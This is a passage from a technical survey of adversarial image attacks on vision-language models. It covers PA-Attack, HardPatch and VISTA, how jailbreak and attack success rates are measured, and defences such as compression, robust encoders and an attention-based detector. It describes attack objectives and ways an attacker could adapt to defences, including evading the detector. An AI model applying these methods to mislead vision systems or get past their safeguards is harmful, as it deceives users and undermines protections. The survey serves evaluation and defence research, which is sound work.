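When an attack only pushes the embedding away from the clean one, PGD has no direction to follow at the clean image, because the similarity there is 1, its highest possible value, and every slope is zero. VT-Attack therefore begins with a little random noise. Even then, many directions are equally good. If the clean embedding is (1, 0), moving to either (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6) lowers the similarity to 0.8, and the random start may determine which way the search goes.

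The later paper *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang et al., 2026), which has the same first authors as VEAttack, argues that this freedom weakens the attack because a search without a guide overfits to a few patches. The altered image then misleads the model about some features of the scene but not others, so the attack may ruin a caption but not the answer to a question about a sign or a colour.

PA-Attack gives the search somewhere to go. The attacker runs 3,000 unrelated photographs through the encoder, sorts their embeddings into 20 clusters and averages each cluster into a prototype. For every image under attack, the method picks the least similar prototype, p. With vᵢ′ for the altered embedding of patch i and vᵢ for the clean one, it then maximises

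the average of −cos(vᵢ′, vᵢ) + λ · cos(vᵢ′, pᵢ) over all i

The prototype is a blend of many photographs and doesn't correspond to any answer the attacker wants. PA-Attack also gives more weight to the patches that receive the most attention inside the encoder, and recalculates these weights after 50 of its 150 steps.

With a budget of 4, PA-Attack lowered scores by an average of 75.1% across three models and five tests, compared with 68.4% for VEAttack. Only part of that lead comes from the prototype. The table shows the percentage drop in scores on LLaVA-1.5 as Mei and colleagues changed one thing at a time. The first two columns are captioning tests and the last two are question-answering tests.

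| Version | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repulsion only, 100 steps | 93.8 | 91.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 |
| with a prototype, 100 steps | 95.5 | 94.8 | 76.3 | 52.2 |
| repulsion only, 150 steps | 94.8 | 93.7 | 77.9 | 48.8 |
| full attack, 150 steps | 96.5 | 95.7 | 86.3 | 56.4 |

At 100 steps, the prototype added between 1.7 and 3.8 points. On TextVQA, a test made up of questions about text in pictures, 50 extra steps without a prototype helped more than the prototype did. The gain also depended on how the attackers built the prototypes. When they kept 2,048 dimensions of the photographs' embeddings for clustering instead of 1,024, the average over three of the tests was slightly lower than with no prototype.

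The prototype also does not have to be very different from the image. Averaged over COCO, Flickr30k and VQAv2, the full attack reached 82.9% with the least similar prototype, 81.6% with the most similar one and 81.8% with a plain average of the photographs. It reached only 61.4% when aimed at the single most similar photograph, because moving towards that photograph conflicts with moving away from the original. A fixed and fairly general target seems to help.

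This is the most direct evidence on whether a fixed direction limits an attack, since the encoder, budget and number of steps stay the same when the prototype is added. Modest guidance helped. The comparison is still a special case, because the prototype is used alongside the repulsion and the attacker accepts any wrong answer.

### Using only the victim's answers

An attacker can also avoid both a target and a surrogate by querying the victim. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HardPatch, which divides the image into equal patches and blacks them out one at a time. It compares the victim's answer for each altered image with its answer for the original. The attack then starts with the patches whose removal changes the answer most.

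HardPatch then replaces the first patch with noise and tries a set of small random changes to it. In the untargeted version, it keeps the changes that make the victim's answer less similar to the original, averages them and moves the patch in that direction. If two out of four changes lower the similarity, the step follows the average of those two and ignores the others. The query method in AttackVLM would instead weight all four by the size of their effects and reverse any that raised the similarity. If the answer is still too close to the original after a set number of steps, HardPatch moves on to the next patch.

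HardPatch uses the victim model's own first answer as its reference point, so the attacker doesn't have to write a target. But it still needs an outside model, a CLIP text encoder, to measure how similar two answers are. HardPatch also replaces whole patches, which makes its changes easier to see than a faint pattern over the whole image. Ai and colleagues argue that leaving the rest of the picture untouched makes up for this.

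### What the attacker still needs

The table sorts the attacks by two kinds of dependence. PA-Attack is in the first row because it has to move its images closer to a prototype, even though it does not target a particular answer.

| | Surrogate | Victim's own components or answers |
|---|---|---|
| **External target** | AttackVLM's image matching, M-Attack | TokRA, PA-Attack |
| **No external target** | MABA, Mirage in the Eyes on closed models | VEAttack, VT-Attack, HardPatch, Mirage in the Eyes with full access |

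Only VEAttack and the full-access version of Mirage in the Eyes need nothing from outside the victim. VT-Attack uses a caption and a text encoder, and HardPatch uses a text encoder. VEAttack needs the victim's vision encoder, which an attacker can download for many open models but not for a closed commercial one. In the second row, only MABA and Mirage in the Eyes have results on commercial models, and both used a surrogate to get them. Even without an external target, an attack that uses a surrogate therefore still depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim.

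The attacks in the two rows also have different goals. Zini and colleagues found, with the same encoder and budget, that causing any error is much easier than causing a chosen one. A targeted attack that misses its target can still make the answer wrong, so it's fair to test one on how often it causes errors, as Li, Yang and colleagues did. But VEAttack can't be tested on how often it produces a chosen answer.

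The papers also measure success in different units. Mirage in the Eyes counts invented sentences and words, VEAttack reports the drop in a score for wording, and VT-Attack's judges counted wrong answers. MABA's score of 42 on GPT-5 could come from captions that were all about half right, or from a mix of good captions and completely wrong ones. Ai and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful if the text differs at all from the original answer, so changing "a dog lying on the grass" to "a dog on the grass" would count. They count a targeted attack as successful only if it produces the exact preset text.

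## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

The reported success rate for the same attack can be twice as high in one paper as in another. Li and colleagues reported that M-Attack succeeded in 95% of attempts on GPT-4o. When Wang and colleagues reran it with the same budget and number of steps, it succeeded in 47%. The two tests used different photographs, targets and rules for success. Li and colleagues accepted any answer that a language model scored above 0.3 for similarity to the target, while Wang and colleagues counted only answers that GPT-4 judged to match the target text. In the second test, 87% of the answers no longer described the original photograph, so about 40% were wrong but didn't match the target either.

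### One answer, three measures

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the target text described a cat sitting between a window and blinds. Claude 3.5 described the altered picture as a "stylized or glitchy digital rendering" of a cat near a window or glass door. Three common measures would treat this answer differently. The scores and keywords below are invented, but the rules come from published tests.

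Claude 3.5's descriptions of unaltered photographs had an average CLIP similarity of 0.256 to their randomly chosen target texts, while UniDiffuser's averaged 0.422. A score of 0.55 after an attack would therefore be a rise of about 0.29 for Claude 3.5 but only 0.13 for UniDiffuser.

Keyword matching gives a clearer result. Li and colleagues use three levels: at least one keyword, more than half, and all of them. If the keywords are "cat", "window" and "blinds", the answer contains two of the three, so it passes the first two levels and fails the third.

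The instructions for the similarity judge reserve scores from 0.5 to 0.7 for answers that have the same subject but are missing details. A score of 0.6 would count as a success with a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5, but as a failure with a threshold of 0.7.

None of the three measures penalises the word "glitchy", though it might make a user suspicious. Li and colleagues even instruct the judge to keep the score high when one description adds information that doesn't contradict the other.

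### Equal CLIP scores, unequal success

Wang and colleagues measured both CLIP scores and success rates, and their results show that the two are only loosely related. Text matching on MiniGPT-4 and M-Attack on UniDiffuser both had an average CLIP score of about 0.55, but text matching produced the target in 72.0% of cases and M-Attack in 23.1%.

Subtracting the CLIP score for unaltered photographs removes only part of the problem. Text matching raised the average score by similar amounts on MiniGPT-4 (0.23) and UniDiffuser (0.24), but its success rates were 72.0% and 48.2%, respectively. A few perfect matches can produce the same average as many partial ones. CLIP may also ignore word order, so an answer that names the right objects but gets their relation wrong could still score well. The score is most useful for comparing attacks on the same victim model with the same text encoder.

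### The threshold and the keywords

Success rates from a similarity judge depend heavily on the threshold. The table combines Li and colleagues' test of M-Attack on 1,000 images with a test of a newer attack, VISTA, on 100. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces VISTA, which is designed to concentrate its changes where they are most likely to affect the answer. To find those regions, it covers parts of the photograph with grey patches, asks a model about each version and compares the answers. The VISTA results below come from the version that queries the victim model itself.

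| Attack and victim | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 86.8% | 61.4% | 39.9% | 23.4% |
| M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 | 76.3% | 44.4% | 28.4% | 15.0% |
| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | 19.4% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| VISTA, GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| VISTA, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| VISTA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

More than half of the successes behind VISTA's 70% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 are weak matches that no longer count when the threshold is raised from 0.3 to 0.5. There is no standard threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) calls 0.5 conventional, while M-Attack and VISTA use 0.3.

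The judge also gives coarse scores. In the test on 1,000 images, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 produced identical success rates for every model, and so did 0.6 and 0.7. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4, however, lowered M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o by 25 points. Li and colleagues count scores above 0.3 as successes, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count scores of 0.3 or more. This difference could matter because the scores are so coarse, but neither paper reports how many answers scored exactly 0.3.

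The ranking of attacks is more stable than their success rates. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports a consistent order at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Attacks with similar rates can still swap ranks. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack was ahead of M-Attack at 0.3 but behind it at 0.5 (4.6% against 5.5%).

Some of the reported successes were judged very generously. In the test behind M-Attack's 95% success rate on GPT-4o, only 82% of the answers contained even one keyword from the target, so at least 13 of the 95 successes contained none. A single keyword match is also weak evidence of success, because an answer can contain a common word by chance. AttackVLM produced such a match in 7% to 9% of attempts on GPT-4o, but the judge accepted only 2% of its answers.

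The choice of measure can also decide which attack looks better. On GPT-5, VISTA scored slightly higher than M-Attack with the similarity judge, 97% to 96%. But answers contained at least two of the three keywords in 63% of cases under M-Attack and only 39% under VISTA. Likewise, on Gemini 3.5 Flash, VISTA led 85% to 81% on similarity but trailed 29% to 55% on keywords.

To check the judge, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three annotators, who didn't know its decisions, assess 300 answers to images from the version of VISTA that never questions the victim. The annotators counted 77.7% as matching the target, compared with the judge's 79.3%, and agreed with the judge on 93.7% of the answers. This is good evidence that a threshold of 0.3 captures what people mean by a rough match. But the annotators accepted 92% of GPT-5's answers, although only 35% of GPT-5's answers contained two or more keywords,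 so the annotators, like the judge, must have tolerated many missing details. The success rate varied by at most three percentage points on each model across four wordings of the request for a description.

Small samples add uncertainty. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval is 90.2% to 98.4% for a measured rate of 96%, and 72.2% to 87.5% for a rate of 81%. A difference of a few points between two attacks may be due to the choice of images.

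### When is a jailbreak successful?

Jailbreaks usually have no single target answer to compare with. Many studies instead search for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" and count every other answer as a success:

success rate = 1 − refusal rate

Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, object that a model may neither refuse nor comply. It may misread the picture, repeat the question or write about something else. The first stage of their evaluation therefore has three outcomes:

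refusal + failure to follow the instruction + compliance = 100%

A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, first classifies each answer and distinguishes three kinds of refusal: hard refusals give no information, soft ones give only general background, and partial ones answer some of the request and withhold the rest. In the second stage, the judge rates how specific and useful the harmful help is from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The judge assesses every answer three times, the researchers use the majority result, and people check difficult cases.

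The difference was largest for Llama 3.2 Vision. Over four collections of harmful requests, it refused in some form 20% of the time, failed to follow the instruction 76% of the time and complied 4% of the time. The simple formula would give a success rate of 80%. Many of the failures were stock replies about not identifying people, though the pictures contained no personal information. A stricter reader might count these replies as refusals, but they gave no harmful help.

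One of the four collections used images with adversarial changes to their pixels. The last column shows what the simple formula would report.

| Model | Hard or soft refusal | Partial refusal | Instruction not followed | Complied | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 97% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 91% | 7% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 60% | 15% | 6% | 19% | 25% |
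| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42% | 16% | 33% | 9% | 42% |

The simple formula ranks Llama 3.2 Vision as the easiest model to jailbreak with these images, but LLaVA-1.5 actually complied most often. Ren and colleagues attribute the low rates on newer models to better safety training. Poor transfer could also explain them, since images of this kind rarely jailbreak a model they weren't made for.

The severity scores measure how harmful a model's answers are, separately from how often it complies. InternVL complied with 2% of these requests and its answers scored 0.90, while Llama complied with 9% and its answers scored 0.49. The overall severity figures are less reliable, because one of them is 1.43 on a scale that ends at 1.

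A scoring scheme cannot correct for poorly chosen test requests. Some collections treat any request for medical, legal or financial advice as harmful, including a question about remedies for high blood pressure. Commercial developers generally let their models answer such questions with a warning. When Ren and colleagues removed these requests, both the success rates and the severity scores fell.

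### Do the rates hold on newer models?

Published tests do not cover the newest models of late 2026. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests from October 2026, which are among the most recent, covered GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Newer models have not shown steadily better resistance in tests so far. M-Attack's success rate rose from 95% on GPT-4o to 96% on GPT-5, and from 78% on Gemini 2.0 to 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. On Claude, it was 29% for version 3.5, 37% for version 3.7 and 9% for Sonnet 4.6. Different groups ran these tests, so small changes are weak evidence, but the drop on Sonnet 4.6 is large enough to take seriously.

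Testing with a large budget may hide improvements in robustness. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both fail almost every time at the usual budget of 16. With a budget of 8, M-Attack succeeded in 82% of attempts on GPT-4o and 63% on GPT-5. With a budget of 4, the rates were 26% and 18%. GPT-5 may therefore be somewhat harder to fool than GPT-4o.

A low success rate for one attack also doesn't mean that others will fail. M-Attack succeeded only 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but VISTA succeeded 64% of the time without querying Claude, using the open model Qwen3-VL to choose the regions. Another version of VISTA does query Claude, and its success rate fell from 70% to 19% when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy switched off the choice of regions. With extended thinking on, the version that uses Qwen3-VL still succeeded 60% of the time. But the average similarity in that test was only 0.27, so the successful answers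 can't have averaged more than 0.45, and many must have been weak matches.

Attacks that only damage the encoder's output have had less effect on newer open models. PA-Attack cut the scores of older models by about three quarters, but in Mei and colleagues' tests it cut those of Qwen3-VL and InternVL2 by an average of 38%, even with twice the budget. The tasks were different, which weakens the comparison. One consisted of yes-or-no questions, where guessing already scores about 50%.

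Question-answering scores can also understate the damage. In one failed attack, the model still said that the zebras in a picture were black and white. Mei and colleagues point out that a language model can give this answer without seeing the picture, so the right answer doesn't prove that the model processed the image correctly.

Commercial models can change without a new name. *JECA^2* (2026), which attacks models that detect faked images, therefore describes its results as snapshots of the versions available at the time. It recommends recording the exact model identifier, the date, the prompt and every raw answer. It also counts only images that the model correctly identified as fake before the attack, so the model's ordinary mistakes can't inflate the success rate.

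### Compression and purification

A service could process every image before the model receives it. Wang and colleagues tested four ways of doing this against their SGHA-Attack, which matches images to several target pictures at several layers. Bit reduction leaves 16 brightness levels per colour instead of 256. JPEG compression discards fine detail. ComDefend compresses and rebuilds the image with a neural network. DiffPure adds noise, then removes it with an image generator, which may remove the attack too.

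Bit reduction rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest of 16 levels, which are 17 units apart. A pixel of brightness 100 rounds to 102. If an attack raises the pixel to 108, it still rounds to 102 and the change disappears. If the attack lowers it to 92, it rounds to 85, and a change of 8 becomes one of 17. Bit reduction erases some changes but enlarges others, so it's not surprising that it was the weakest of the four defences.

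The table shows how often SGHA-Attack still produced the target with a budget of 8.

| Victim | No defence | Bit reduction | JPEG | ComDefend | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 89.4% | 81.7% | 77.1% | 56.0% | 27.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 94.7% | 73.9% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 18.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.7% | 74.4% | 25.1% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 95.6% | 73.4% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA | 96.4% | 76.4% | 38.1% | 18.0% | 11.9% |
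| LLaVA-NeXT | 73.4% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 7.4% | 3.8% |

Ordinary JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75 removed more than half of SGHA-Attack's targeted successes on five of the six models, and DiffPure removed at least two thirds on all six. Wang and colleagues call the attack robust, and it did hold up better than older ones. For example, JPEG compression cut AttackVLM's image matching on BLIP-2 from 82.8% to 12.4%.

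Errors of any kind were harder to prevent. After JPEG compression, 70.1% of LLaVA's answers still failed to describe the original photograph. Some of those errors may come from the compression rather than the attack. Wang and colleagues don't report how well the models describe unaltered photographs after compression, so the defence's effect on answers for ordinary users is also unknown.

The attack did not account for the defences. An attacker who expected JPEG compression could include an approximation of it in each step of the search, much as M-Attack includes random crops. Attacks on commercial models also usually use twice the budget of this test, so their adversarial images might survive the defences better.

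### Encoders trained to resist attacks

Developers can instead retrain the vision encoder on adversarial images, and TeCoA and FARE are two ways of doing this for CLIP. TeCoA trains the encoder to keep matching an attacked picture with the correct text. FARE needs no texts. It trains a new encoder to give an attacked picture nearly the same embedding that the old encoder gave the clean one:

E_new(x + δ) ≈ E_old(x)

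for the most damaging δ that the search finds within the budget. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, a developer can put the encoder into an existing LVLM without retraining the rest.

Mei and colleagues tested both encoders against VEAttack and PA-Attack. The first two columns are captioning scores, and the third is accuracy on questions about text in pictures.

| Encoder and attack | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA |
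|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, no attack | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 |
| ordinary, PA-Attack | 4.1 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| TeCoA, VEAttack | 43.9 | 24.2 | 16.5 |
| TeCoA, PA-Attack | 25.8 | 15.1 | 10.6 |
| FARE, VEAttack | 51.1 | 34.1 | 22.2 |
| FARE, PA-Attack | 47.5 | 30.7 | 14.1 |

The PA-Attack paper presents the results as evidence of the attack's strength, because PA-Attack did more damage than VEAttack in every case. The same figures are encouraging for defenders. FARE raised the COCO captioning score under PA-Attack from 4.1 to 47.5, though that is still well below half the score of an ordinary encoder not under attack.

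The table omits the robust encoders' scores on clean images, so some of the remaining loss may come from the retraining. The 13-point gap on clean images between the robust LLaVA models in MABA's tests and LLaVA-OneVision is only a rough guide to the loss from retraining, because LLaVA-OneVision is a different and newer model.

This was a harder test than the one for compression. VEAttack and PA-Attack both compute their gradients through the victim's encoder, so the attacker presumably had access to the retrained version. MABA, which used only a surrogate, had much less effect on models with robust encoders.

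### Detecting an attack with an irrelevant question

A service could also look for adversarial images and refuse to process them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, look for such images by asking the model a simple question unrelated to the user's request, such as "Is there a clock?" They ignore the answer itself and record the attention from its first word to each part of the image. For yes-or-no questions, this pattern is fairly regular on clean images and noticeably different on adversarial ones.

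The detector is a simple classifier trained on the attention patterns for clean and attacked versions of 5,000 photographs. The patterns differ so clearly that a rule using only two attention values caught 90% of the attacks, although it also flagged about 15% of the clean images.

The full detector caught 96.5% of images made by attacking the whole model with a budget of 8, and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. It caught every image from an attack on the encoder alone, which wasn't in its training data, but in that test it also flagged 10% of clean images. That false alarm rate is a serious problem when attacks are rare. The test had 1,000 clean images and 100 adversarial ones, so half of the alarms were false. If only one image in a thousand were adversarial, there would be about 100 false alarms for every true one.

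Zhang and colleagues reduced false alarms by asking three irrelevant questions and flagging an image only if at least two of them raised an alarm. In the mix of 1,000 and 100, the share of flagged images that were attacks rose from 50% to 89%, and the detector still caught every attack on the encoder. On photographs from a different collection, that share was only 64%, even though all three questions had to raise an alarm.

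The detector relies on visible disturbance in the attention pattern, so it catches fewer attacks that make only small changes. It caught 38% of attacks with a perturbation budget of 2, 83% with a budget of 4 and 98.5% with a budget of 16. On four versions of InstructBLIP, it also caught at least 98% of 200 images from Attack-Bard, which were made using surrogate models and had fooled commercial chatbots. At least 90% of its alarms in these tests were correct.

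Each irrelevant question requires one extra run of the model, though a service could ask the second and third only about images flagged by the first. The detector also needs a separate classifier for each model and access to the model's attention values, which a developer has but an outside customer usually doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tested only BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP models, which pass just 32 image tokens to the language model.

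The evaluation didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector. With access to the model, such an attacker could add a term to the attack's objective to keep the attention pattern for "Is there a clock?" close to that of a clean image. Choosing the question at random for each image would make this harder, but the attacker could optimize against many questions.
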